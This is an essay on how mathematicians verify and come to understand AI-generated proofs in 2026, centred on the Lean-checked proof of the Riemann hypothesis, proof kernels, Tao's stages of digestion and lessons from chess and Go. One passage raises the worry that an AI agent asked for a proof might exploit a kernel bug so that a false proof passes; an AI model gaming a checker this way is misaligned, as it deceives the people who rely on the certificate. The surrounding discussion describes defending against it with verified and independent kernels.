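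Duede and Davey argue that this method works even for a proof that is too long for people to verify. The AI system can write the proof in a formal language, and people can run a separate program to check it. They understand this checker as well as Appel and Haken understood their program. At any point they could say, for example, that it is testing whether inference 15,435 correctly applies a rule of logic. If the checker finds no errors, people know that a correct proof exists, and therefore that the theorem is true, even if no human could follow the proof or the process that produced it. This knowledge comes from the checker. If the AI system merely asserted the theorem, people could rely only on its track record.

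This is a convincing account of how people can know that a theorem is true, and it partly supports the continuity argument. Most mathematicians will not have examined the checker and will rely on colleagues who have, as they already do for published proofs. But Duede and Davey set out to explain knowledge, and on their account people can know that a theorem is true without any idea why it holds. Their method also suits mathematics better than other subjects, because a program can check every inference in a proof but cannot confirm by logic alone that a drug works. They leave open how far scientists could attach similar checkers to AI systems in other fields.

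### A tool that finds the idea

Moradifam traces a line of mathematical tools from symbolic notation and tables of logarithms to calculators and computer algebra systems. These tools let people get results without doing all the work, and many users couldn't explain how they operate, though somebody could. To multiply 456 by 789 with a table of logarithms, a clerk looks up their logarithms, 2.6590 and 2.8971, adds them to get 5.5561, and uses the table in reverse to get about 359,800 (the exact answer is 359,784). The clerk could do this for years without knowing that it works because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, but would still rely on a method that other people understood and had chosen for a reason.

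In the harder precedents, too, people used the tool to carry out a method they had already decided on. Hutchins's sailors relied on the principle that two bearings fix a position. Appel and Haken planned their proof before they gave the computer its cases, and Hales planned his.

An AI system can also choose the method. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number could grow only slightly faster than *n*, at most as *n* to a power that approaches 1. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model refuted the conjecture. Moradifam reports that the model used ideas from algebraic number theory to construct sets of points with at least *n* to the power 1 + ε such pairs, for some fixed ε greater than zero. Mathematicians then checked and explained the result. Their role differed from that of Appel and Haken, who had known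 what their computer was looking for and why.

People who think that little has changed can reply that human colleagues are opaque too. Nobody knows what happened in Thurston's brain when he had an idea, and he may not have known either. This reply shows that an opaque process of discovery need not be a problem, since mathematicians never required one another to explain how an idea came to them, only to explain the idea. An AI system that presents its idea clearly enough for people to use may therefore contribute to human understanding much as a colleague does. A system that supplies only an enormous formal proof is more like Burge's opaque genius, except that people can now check the proof with software instead of relying on the genius's track record.

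Collective knowledge has always included things that are not human, but this supports the continuity argument less than it seems to. The tools in the old network did not come up with ideas; those came from human colleagues, who could usually explain them to others. An AI system that finds a proof is not human and does come up with ideas, so neither precedent fully covers it. *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2024) introduces the word "midtended" for cases that fall between what a person deliberately creates and what a tool adds from outside.

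Cutts (2026) writes in *AI is turning math into a science* that mathematicians are used to being "telescope and astronomer in one". If AI replaces only the telescope, mathematicians can still decide where to point it and try to explain what they see. A system that selects the method also does some of the astronomer's work. Moradifam expects mathematicians to become less like builders and more like interpreters, trying to find meaning in proofs they did not construct.

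On Hutchins's ship, replacing the chart with a satellite receiver would change little, because engineers know how the receiver calculates a position. Suppose the navy instead installed a trained network that gave the right position on every test voyage, though nobody knew how. The captain could sensibly steer by it in familiar waters. But if it gave an unexpected position in fog, the crew could not retrace how the network reached it to find out whether it was a mistake or reflected something they had missed. A mathematician with a proof checker is better off, because the checker can rule out a mistake in the proof, although it can't explain what the mathematician had missed.

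## Checking a proof that nobody has read

In November 2026 number theorists were in roughly this position with the Riemann hypothesis. They could check a proof of it by computer but had no explanation they could read.

### The hypothesis and the release

For any number *s* greater than 1, the zeta function is the sum ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …. Mathematicians extend it to all complex numbers except 1. A complex number has a real part and an imaginary part, so the complex numbers form a plane. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and mathematicians call these zeros trivial. The Riemann hypothesis is that every other zero has a real part of ½, which puts all of them on one line in the plane.

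The zeros determine the error in the standard estimate of how many primes there are up to a given number. Up to a million, the estimate is about 78,628 and the true count is 78,498, an error of about 130. If the hypothesis is true, the error never grows much faster than the square root of the number, which for a million is 1,000.

Alpöge announced the proof in a four-page note and released it as a Lean archive in 14 parts. According to Maier, volunteers who unpacked the archive counted 175,187 files and about 819,000 theorems and lemmas, in some 17 million lines of uncommented code. There was no paper. Alpöge first said that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge later called this figure a joke and that the real length was about 60,000 pages.

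The archive culminates in five theorems. One is the Riemann hypothesis, another restates it in slightly different notation, and three extend it to Dirichlet L-functions. These functions are used to study the primes in a sequence such as 3, 7, 11, 15, 19, just as the zeta function is used to study all primes.

### How Lean certifies a theorem

The theorem that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*² makes a small example. In Lean, the statement and the proof by induction can look like this:

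```
theorem sum_odd (n : ℕ) :
    ∑ i ∈ Finset.range n, (2 * i + 1) = n ^ 2 := by
  induction n with
  | zero => simp
  | succ k ih => rw [Finset.sum_range_succ, ih]; ring
```

Everything before the symbol `:=` is the statement. The variable *i* runs from 0 to *n* − 1, so 2*i* + 1 runs through the first *n* odd numbers. The remaining lines are instructions for building a proof by induction. Lean simplifies the first case, and in the next case it splits off the last odd number, applies the assumption about *k* and finishes with algebra.

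Lean and its users then certify the theorem in several steps.

1. Lean looks up the definition of every term in the statement. Here, the sum and the range come from Mathlib, a large library of mathematics that volunteers write and experts review. Those definitions use simpler ones, which use simpler ones still.
2. Lean follows the instructions and builds a complete proof in which every inference is explicit. The software that does this is complicated and may have faults, but a faulty proof should fail at the next step.
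3. A small program called the kernel checks each inference against a fixed list of logical rules. It rejects the proof if any inference breaks a rule.
4. Lean lists the axioms that the proof depends on. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs three. One makes statements that imply each other interchangeable, another lets a proof pick an element from any non-empty collection, and another lets a proof treat related objects as equal, as people do with 1/2 and 2/4. Someone who has skipped part of a proof by typing the placeholder "sorry" will find it on this list.
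5. Users can export the finished proof to a file and run other kernels on it, which different programmers wrote in different languages.

These steps are the same whoever or whatever found the proof, but they all depend on the kernel. For many years people found very few kernel bugs that would have let a false proof through. In 2026 AI systems became good at finding them, and some people worried that an AI agent asked for a proof might exploit a bug instead. Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* that he had not seen an agent try this unless told to, but he still spent much of that summer working towards a kernel with a proof of its own reliability.

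The result was con-leche, which Claude wrote under Breitner's supervision, together with a proof that it can never accept a proof of a false statement. De Moura (2026) describes the limits of this guarantee in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. The proof assumes that set theory is free of contradictions. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system strong enough for arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. The proof also doesn't cover the compiler, the program that turns con-leche's code into something a computer can run. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into another language, Rust, because two unrelated compilers are very unlikely to have the same fault. De Moura, who created Lean, now distributes this translation, con-ron, along with con-leche and two older independent kernels, nanoda and lean4lean.

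Suppose Lean's own kernel and these four each had a one in a hundred chance of accepting a given false proof. If their faults were independent, the chance that all five would accept it would be one in ten billion. The real chance is higher because all five implement the same logic and con-ron copies con-leche's method. But all five would accept a false proof only if each had a flaw that let it through.

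### Four checks in a day

In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), published eight days before Alpöge's release, Kevin Buzzard listed four questions to ask about any Lean code written by AI. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities answered all four in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and expressed "full confidence" in the proof.

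Buzzard first asks whether the formal statement matches the theorem as mathematicians understand it. Alpöge and Claude had used a definition of the Riemann hypothesis already in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and in number theory had reviewed before anyone had a proof to promote.

Next, the code has to compile, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors. Dozens of people reported that it did. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) of MIT recorded zero errors in 175,187 files. He also found that the copy of Mathlib the proof relied on was byte-for-byte identical to the official one, so nobody had altered a definition there.

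The code must also prove the same statement that people have read. Lean's notation lets a user redefine the whole numbers, or addition, and then prove something that only looks like a famous theorem. The volunteers therefore wrote a short file that contains the five statements with their proofs left blank and relies only on Mathlib. Two independent programs compared this file with what the archive proves and found an exact match.

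The last question is whether Lean accepted the proof because of a bug. Sutherland exported the proof to a file of about 62 gigabytes, which contains no instructions to run and so can't interfere with the programs that check it. The checker Nanoda accepted the file after 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and con-leche accepted it after just over three minutes on 64. Lean4lean checked the proof's individual files one at a time and hit its step limit on five of them, which passed once Sutherland raised the limit. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean could neither accept nor reject the proof, because they couldn't handle one construction in it. The theorems depended only on the three standard axioms.

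The joint statement lists Lean's own kernel among the programs that had checked the exported proof. Maier wrote the next morning that the kernel was still running on the complete file, although it had already accepted every file in the archive separately. Rubinstein, at the University of Waterloo, started again from the archive Alpöge had published and got the same results as Sutherland for the compilation, the axioms, Lean's kernel and nanoda. Another Anthropic researcher used Claude to produce a much shorter proof of the same five statements, and Rubinstein reported on 26 November that it had passed all six kernels he ran on it, including two versions of Lean's own. No check has rejected either proof.

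Claude helped find the proof, wrote con-leche, and helped both Sutherland and Rubinstein run their checks, so someone might reasonably worry about a shared blind spot, or about something worse. But nanoda and lean4lean predate the proof and don't depend on it, and Sutherland published the exported file with commands that anyone can run without an AI system.

### What a person still has to read

No program can check whether a formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by it. According to the reference manual for Lean, the kernel's acceptance of a theorem is meaningful only to someone who thinks the formal statement matches its intended meaning and who trusts the people who wrote the libraries it uses. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* points out that anyone can write a complicated statement, name it "TheRiemannHypothesis" and prove it.

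Buzzard gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. A short, natural-looking version in Lean is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement. People would soon notice this sort of mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. The dangerous mistakes are those that make a statement easier to prove. If someone wrote conditions that no numbers could meet, the theorem would apply to no numbers and its proof would take one line.

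To check a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a person would have to read only about twenty lines, including the list of axioms. Mathlib defines the hypothesis as the statement that any complex number *s* with ζ(*s*) = 0 has real part ½, provided *s* is neither 1 nor a negative even integer. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* tests this definition by removing one condition at a time. Without the condition about even numbers, the statement is false, because ζ(−2) = 0.

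The condition that *s* is not 1 excludes a point where the zeta function has no value. A function in Lean must have a value everywhere, and Lean sets 1/0 equal to 0. As a result, Mathlib's zeta function has a meaningless value of about −0.977 at 1. David Loeffler first announced a formal version of the hypothesis without any condition about 1. Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out that if the meaningless value had happened to be 0, the formal hypothesis would have been false for a reason that has nothing to do with primes. It isn't 0, so the extra condition makes no difference.

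The three statements about Dirichlet L-functions deserve more suspicion, because they came with the archive instead of from Mathlib. Two of them cover only zeros whose real part is strictly greater than 0. They would be false if they included real part 0, since some of these functions have many zeros there. The same text can also mean different things in different versions of Mathlib, because its definitions change. The original archive and the shorter proof use different versions, and Sutherland noted that he had not formally checked that they are equivalent.

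Readers who can't judge whether Mathlib defines the zeta function correctly can instead read a statement about divisors and logarithms. Mathematicians already knew that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to Robin's inequality, in which the divisors of every whole number *n* above 5,040 add up to less than about 1.781 × *n* × log(log *n*). Someone had also formalised the connection. Maier reports that volunteers combined this work with Alpöge's proof and that the result passed a full comparison and check.

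Other formal statements are much harder to read. Buzzard found that a statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relied on more than 10,000 lines of code that were not yet in Mathlib. The classification of finite simple groups needs about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the ones for the sporadic groups. He thinks Axiom's proof of the formal statement is the strongest evidence that the statement is right. The proof is evidence because if one sporadic group had the wrong definition, a real group would be missing from the list and the theorem would be false. A definition that was too broad would be harder to catch, because it would make the theorem easier to prove.

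People can also misread what a certificate covers. Of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code in October 2026, Buzzard counted about 38 in which the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra from 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved the full conjecture. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found that the formal proof of OpenAI's result on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, does not correspond to the written one. They argue that no general method can guarantee a faithful translation from ordinary mathematical prose into Lean. So a formal proof can be correct and still give no support to the argument that people read.

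As Torres points out, the Riemann proof avoided this problem because it had no written argument. The problem will return with every explanation that people write. The kernels' acceptance of Alpöge's code does not show that Rubinstein's guide is correct.

### The same certificate for a proof people understood

Two months earlier, Anthropic had announced that one of its models had completed a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. At 13.4 million lines, it is not much shorter than the original Riemann proof. But Fermat's Last Theorem already had a human proof, a 129-page one by Andrew Wiles from the 1990s. As Bailey (2026) recounts in *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem*, other people spent months checking it. Wiles and his former student Richard Taylor had to repair the flaw that Katz's question exposed in the 1993 version.

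Buzzard, who has a five-year grant to formalise the theorem himself, ran out of memory when he tried to compile Anthropic's code on his own machine. Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores, and the proof passed. In Xena's *FLT* (2026) he congratulated the company and added that the work "tells us essentially nothing" mathematically. The code follows an exposition from 1995, and he had already been 99.9% sure of the theorem, while most number theorists had been 100% sure. He was impressed that a machine could now formalise thousands of pages of research in under two weeks. He expects this to expose papers that depend on results "known to the experts" that nobody has written down.

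Even for a proof as well known as that of Fermat's Last Theorem, the Lean check covered the final theorem better than the literature behind it. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, used AI agents to compare parts of the code with the papers it drew on. Some intermediate results in the code were narrower than the published ones, because the proof needed only a special case, and others used different definitions. None of the differences he found amounted to an error in the papers or the code.

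If the Fermat code disappeared, mathematicians would lose a little certainty about the proof and some useful software. They could still teach Wiles's argument, apply it to other equations and explain which step had gone wrong in 1993. If the Riemann code had disappeared on 21 November, everyone except Alpöge and a few colleagues would have had only a four-page note. The kernels had accepted both proofs under the same rules, so their acceptance can't explain the difference. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard's remark to The Register about the new situation: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

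### Whether the code deserves to be called a proof

Some philosophers and mathematicians think that a proof with no explanation lacks something essential. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof, unlike other kinds of evidence, gives people reasons to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it, because in principle they can check it themselves. To do so they must be able to grasp its ideas, and for a community to agree on it, its members must be able to pass those ideas on. De Toffoli and Duede conclude that a proof has to be intelligible and shareable. The Riemann code is neither, whereas ordinary proofs are both, even though they leave gaps and often contain small mistakes.

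De Toffoli and Duede also question the usual explanation of why ordinary proofs work, which is that someone could in principle turn each one into a formal proof. On that explanation, formal proofs are the ideal and readable proofs are a convenient substitute. They think the large number of AI-written formal proofs gives mathematicians a reason to choose a different ideal.

The weak part of this case is its appeal to independence from other people's word. Sutherland did not have to take Alpöge's word for anything, because he ran a program whose rules he could look up. In that respect he was better placed than a group theorist who cited Walter's argument before 2026. Duede himself, writing with Davey in 2024, argued that people can know a theorem in this way. His two views are consistent if knowing that a theorem is true takes less than having the kind of proof mathematicians should want.

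Their case for intelligibility is stronger. In one sense a person could check the Riemann code without a computer, since each inference is simple. At a minute a line and 2,000 hours a year, checking every line would take about 140 years. But someone who finished might still not understand why the hypothesis is true.

In *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) argue that correctness is neither sufficient nor necessary for a proof to have epistemic value. They call a proof correct if someone could formalise it, and they say it has epistemic value if it can do what mathematicians need proofs to do.

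They think correctness is not enough, because a correct proof may establish something no mathematician wants to know and may not help anyone understand the subject. They recall a 1999 thought experiment by Yehuda Rav about an oracle that could tell whether any given mathematical statement was true. Rav thought such an oracle would be a disaster for mathematics, because people invent most mathematical concepts and methods while looking for proofs.

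It is harder to show that correctness is not necessary. Weatherall and Wolfson think logicians could design a formal system to capture any accepted, error-free proof, but they argue that no particular system can be the standard. A proof that ordinary arithmetic is consistent, for example, has to use assumptions from outside arithmetic. They also think that an argument with a serious error can be worth more to mathematicians than many correct ones. One example is Wiles's 1993 version, which nobody could have formalised as it stood but which contained most of what number theorists wanted from a proof.

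Both claims rest on the view that logicians designed formal systems to fit the arguments that mathematicians already accepted. It is therefore no surprise that good proofs can be formalised, and Weatherall and Wolfson think this does not explain why those proofs are valuable.

Weatherall and Wolfson overstate the first claim, that a proof no human can understand doesn't contribute to what mathematicians are doing. The Riemann code has already let mathematicians remove the Riemann hypothesis as a condition from every theorem that assumed it. They partly concede this by allowing that knowing a theorem is true can be useful for proving others. They do show that a certificate can't provide everything people have wanted from proofs.

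### The case for certification

Despite objections about what a certificate lacks, mathematicians who promote Lean emphasise the problems with how they worked before. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* calls mathematicians' reliance on familiar authors and trusted journals a "trust bottleneck". If a result comes with a formal proof, they can build on it regardless of who wrote it or where it appeared.

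Checking a proof with a proof assistant's kernel is much fairer and more reliable than refereeing. Referees go easier on authors with a good record, but a kernel applies the same rules to a Fields medallist, an unknown student and an AI system. It also checks every step, which referees rarely have time to do.

Alpöge works for Anthropic and used its model for the Riemann proof. Maier notes that he announced the result a day after the company's stock-market debut, but Alpöge denies that the timing had a commercial motive. This would have been a serious difficulty if outsiders had needed to judge a conventional paper by his character and the company's. Instead, they could run the check without considering his motives.

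Not everyone can repeat the main check at home. Sutherland advises having about 100 gigabytes of memory, and the quickest alternative needs about 50. A university department can afford such a machine, and a determined amateur can rent one, but most people will still take someone's word that the check succeeded. They can rely on the word of many people, though, including some who would have become famous by finding a mistake.

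Certification also reduces what a sceptic can doubt, from any of the several hundred papers a proof drew on to twenty lines of statement, the definitions behind them, and a handful of kernels. Alex Kontorovich, who has led large projects in Lean, told the Simons Foundation that journals consider whether a paper is correct and whether it is interesting, and that Lean deals only with the first question. Lean will certify even a trivial result such as 17 + 18 = 35, so people still have to judge which results are interesting.

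### Who knows that the hypothesis is true

The Riemann hypothesis is proved, and people know it is true, whatever they decide to call the code. The people with the most direct grounds for knowing this are the mathematicians who read the formal statement, understood how a kernel works and ran at least one. They know that a correct proof exists, and therefore that the theorem is true.

Other mathematicians know the result by testimony, and the testimony is unusually good. Several groups repeated the main checks on separate machines and published their logs. The Lean and Mathlib communities jointly certified the result, a more explicit commitment than group theorists ever made to their classification, and endorsing a false proof would have seriously harmed them. People who read about the result in a newspaper rely on the same testimony, but less directly.

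Hardwig thought that a sound chain of appeals to authority must end with someone who has the evidence. This chain does, but the evidence is that the proof has passed every test. Nobody at the end of the chain, including Alpöge, could have given the kind of mathematical reasons that Wiles gave Katz. Alpöge chose the direction of the work and can explain some of the early ideas, but Claude supplied much of the rest. Alpöge's grounds for believing that the whole proof is correct are the same checks that anyone else can run.

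## Turning machine results into human understanding

The kernels accepted the Riemann proof within days, but most of the work of finding out why the hypothesis is true remained. Mathematicians call this work digestion, which means explaining a proved result, simplifying it and connecting it to known mathematics until other people can understand, teach and use it. If people can digest what machines find, they may lose little by relying on machines to find it. In 2026 they digested some results quickly and had barely started on others.

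### Tao's five stages

Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at the University of California, Los Angeles, divided the work into five stages in a public lecture in July 2026, which he wrote up as *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026). He began with the crude goal of solving as many open problems as possible. A community that pursued only this would collect many wrong proofs, so it also has to verify them. It might then collect correct proofs that nobody understands, so it has to explain them too. Tao reaches the remaining stages by the same reasoning.

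| Stage | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | An open problem | A proposed proof |
| Verification | A proposed proof | A proof that people know is correct |
| Exposition | A correct proof | An account that other mathematicians can follow |
| Acceptance | A readable account | A result that others value and use in their own work |
| Absorption | An accepted result | Part of the standard theory that students learn |

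Tao calls absorption "canonicalization". Mathematicians restate the result in its natural generality, connect it to related results and find "its right proof rather than its first proof". For example, Diophantus knew in antiquity that the product of two sums of two squares is also a sum of two squares, but the explanation by complex numbers came many centuries later.

AI systems already speed up generation and verification, and Tao expects them to get much better at exposition. He thinks they currently often explain trivial steps at length and new ones too briefly. He also cites a more encouraging test, the second round of the First Proof project, in which mathematicians gave four AI systems ten research problems whose solutions had never appeared online. Experts refereed the answers for exposition as well as correctness. Seven of the ten problems received at least one solution that needed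 no more than minor revisions, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars a problem.

Tao also worries that machine-written exposition could become too smooth. Human authors usually leave traces of what they found hard, such as an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, which show readers where to slow down. Tao reproduces a page of a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain, covered in his own frustrated notes from when he was young. He came to understand how Bourgain thought by struggling through such papers.

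Tao thinks acceptance and absorption will be harder to automate. Authors can use their tools to encourage other people to take up a result, but neither the authors nor the tools can do it for them. Absorption also needs broad agreement, which takes a long time to form. Tao considers absorption the most valuable stage and points out that AI systems learned mathematics from the theories it produced.

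His argument about acceptance is partly true by definition. If acceptance means that people have taken a result into their own work, no machine can do it for them, though good machine explanations could make it much faster. His argument about absorption is easier to challenge. Absorption partly involves finding shorter proofs, and an AI system has already helped to shorten the Riemann proof greatly. People would still have to agree on what students should learn.

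### How far people have got with the results of 2026

The unit distance counterexample of May 2026 is probably the machine result that people have come furthest in understanding, and they were reusing its ideas a week later. Mathematicians could understand it quickly partly because OpenAI's model had built it from number theory that people already understood. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* quotes the Fields medallist Tim Gowers as saying that the model used "highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", although he didn't think any human should get credit for the solution.

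The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture was easy to check but hard to explain. The conjecture, from 1939, is about maps that use polynomials to turn a point's coordinates into new ones. One such map sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x* + *y*², *y*). It leaves all areas unchanged, and the polynomial map that sends (*u*, *v*) to (*u* − *v*², *v*) undoes it. The conjecture was that if a polynomial map scales areas, or volumes in higher dimensions, by the same non-zero factor everywhere, then some polynomial map undoes it.

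In July 2026 someone announced a three-dimensional counterexample found with the AI model Fable. A brief calculation verifies it but doesn't explain how anyone would think of such a map. According to *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026), Tao said the construction looked like a "massive miracle" and then wrote a digestion of it. So a machine result can need digesting even when it is short enough to check by hand.

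Mathematicians working on fluids had more help from the people who produced the results. On 8 September Tao (2026) described a proof by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster that, for several equations for fluid flow, a smooth outside force can make some solutions "blow up", or stop being smooth after a finite time. The proof builds a solution by repeatedly adding small, rapidly varying corrections, which the slower parts of the flow then amplify. Buckmaster explained some of the key ideas to Tao over the phone. The arguments contained a lot of AI work, and Alpöge and Buckmaster had spent weeks rewriting them into an acceptable form before outside events made them release the result early.

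On 20 November Alpöge and several collaborators announced three more results. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked them by how well digested they were. The first was a readable proof that a fluid without friction can blow up with no outside force. The second proved the same thing for a fluid with friction. People could broadly see its strategy of building an approximate solution numerically and then proving that an exact one lies nearby, but it still needed a proper write-up. The proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis came last because it existed only as Lean code. Tao expected it to take some time to digest but noted that people could at least ask the human author about it.

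The author could offer little help at first. Quanta Magazine reports that experts in the field cannot make sense of the outline in Alpöge's note, and that one of them said the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously. People have therefore worked mainly from the code. Rubinstein posted a 164-page guide on 21 November and expanded it to 265 pages the next day. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes, and reduces that inequality to the thirteen unproved hypotheses. The second version also works through the simplest case in full and lists the published results that the Lean proof uses.

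On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted the shortened proof. Its compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original, and a more readable edition has about 300,000. Alpöge had bet that "most is unnecessary in the end" (quoted by Landymore). A shorter formal proof is easier to study, but it is still code. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes rebuilding a formal proof on another machine from independently reconstructing its mathematical argument. Several groups had rebuilt the Riemann proof by the end of November, but Rubinstein's guide was still far from a full reconstruction of its argument.

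Number theorists clearly want to understand the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. On 1 December hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne speak about it, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. By early December the proof had passed verification, and people were partway through writing an exposition. Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling its ideas to take years. The proof has been shortened quickly, which is a reason to hope it will take less time, but the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, which few people know.

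### A backlog of results

Hundreds of people are trying to understand the Riemann proof, but most machine results do not get that much attention. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, which reported solutions or progress on 372 problems. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*.

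Suppose mathematicians fully digested 20 of these a year, a figure invented for illustration. They would need 372 ÷ 20 = 18.6 years if no new results arrived. If ten arrived each year, the backlog would shrink by ten a year and last about 37 years. If 20 or more arrived, it would never clear. In the long run, the gap between the rates at which results arrive and are digested matters more than the size of any one release.

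Machines currently produce results much faster than people can read them. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*, reports OpenAI's estimate that each result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro use. At that rate, the October results took about 1,116 hours of such use. Readers of the ten results OpenAI announced in August thought they would need weeks for each. If three weeks is typical, one person would need 1,116 weeks to read the October results, or about 24 years of working time.

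Twenty-four years of work, shared among the 8,000 or so research mathematicians in the United States, comes to less than a day each. Finding the right people is a bigger obstacle than the total labour. Each result needs one of the few people who know its area, and that person has to want to spend weeks on something that will earn little credit.

Mathematicians don't need to digest everything, either, since most published theorems were only ever understood by a few people. But those people nearly always included an author. Chuma and colleagues quote Grant Sanderson, who makes popular videos about mathematics, as saying that "every AI-generated proof is born an unsolved exposition problem". Tao notes that a public database of problems posed by Paul Erdős already contains dozens of AI-generated proofs, many of which no expert has volunteered to vouch for. Some of the people who submitted them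 said they were not qualified to vouch for them either.

### What would speed up digestion

Giving people credit for explanations would probably help most. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) proposes that universities reward "motivated explanations" as they have rewarded new proofs. A proof can begin with a definition that seems to come from nowhere, but a motivated explanation introduces a new idea only after showing the problem it solves. It can start with a simple but wrong idea and then fix it. Readers should feel that they could have discovered the result themselves.

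Sanderson admits that this would raise the status of work like his own, and that no program could check such explanations the way Lean checks proofs. As a rough test, he suggests asking whether a reader can tell where each new idea came from. Hiring committees might still find it hard to compare two explanations, but the present system discourages people from writing them. Gowers spent about half his working time for five years editing *The Princeton Companion to Mathematics*, in which experts introduce more than two dozen fields. He said his Fields Medal had made him feel freer to do it.

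Another way to close the gap is to publish fewer results that people don't yet understand. Tao suggests that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it, and that a proof no human can explain is incomplete even if a computer has verified it. Hexagon, a new server for mathematics papers, has a milder rule that requires contributors to state how much of a paper they understand, according to Quanta Magazine.

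Tao's reasons partly concern what happens after a result. He has observed that when the people who prompted a model can't answer questions about its proof, fewer seminars and collaborations follow and few newcomers enter the area. On 3 September Tao (2026) gave the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow as an example. Engineers can already simulate fluids well, so proving whether solutions blow up would not transform weather forecasting. The problem was valuable mainly for the methods people would develop while working on it, and he feared that an AI solution could spoil it "as a source of further advances".

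Contrary to Tao's rule, a group of mathematicians advised OpenAI on 29 September to release its results without waiting for people to check or even understand all of them (王, 2026, *OpenAI一次性发布700篇数学论文*). Buzzard agreed, arguing that people waste effort when they keep working on a problem a machine has already solved. But the advisers called release "the beginning, not the completion" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI maths release*). András Juhász of Oxford, in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), argues for preserving people's ability to understand and explore mathematics, but not for preserving unsolved problems to protect a familiar way of working.

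The advisers have the better argument about release, and Tao has the better one about credit. Nobody could have begun to digest the Riemann proof if Alpöge had kept the code private until he could lecture on it. But journals and prize committees could treat an unexplained proof as unfinished and reserve a share of the credit for whoever explains it. This would give specialists a reason to spend weeks on someone else's result.

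### What chess and Go players learned from machines

Machines overtook experts in other fields before they overtook mathematicians. When OpenAI announced a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations on 8 September, Buckmaster called it a "Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", after the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) quote him and ask whether AI is about to "solve" mathematics, as people say it has solved chess and Go. Researchers have measured what happened to players' understanding of both games.

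AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Lisa Schut and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to teach people concepts that only the program had learned. The researchers looked for patterns in its internal activity that distinguished the plans it chose from the weaker ones it rejected. They kept a pattern only if it appeared new compared with human games and a weaker version of the program could learn it from examples.

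They then gave four leading grandmasters puzzles that illustrated these concepts. The grandmasters solved some on their own, studied AlphaZero's choices in others, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the last set than on the first, although nobody had explained the concepts to them in words.

The study tested only four people, and without a comparison group it can't rule out that practice or easier puzzles explain some of the gain. It also can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the researchers had discarded whatever the weaker program failed to learn. The study is still good evidence that experts can learn some of what a machine knows, even without an explanation.

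The evidence from Go is much larger but less direct. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They used a strong Go program to compare the player's chance of winning after each move with the chance after the program's own choice. The quality of professional moves improved after DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a leading player, in 2016. Players also made more moves that nobody had played before, and these became better.

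A professional can play a better move without understanding it, by memorising what a program recommends. Sukwoong Choi and colleagues studied 749,190 professional moves in *How does artificial intelligence improve human decision-making?* and found reason to suspect that memorisation explained some of the improvement in play. The improvement was largest early in the game, where players can prepare moves in advance. But players had also been least certain what to do early in the game, so they had the most to learn there. Neither study could separate memorisation from understanding.

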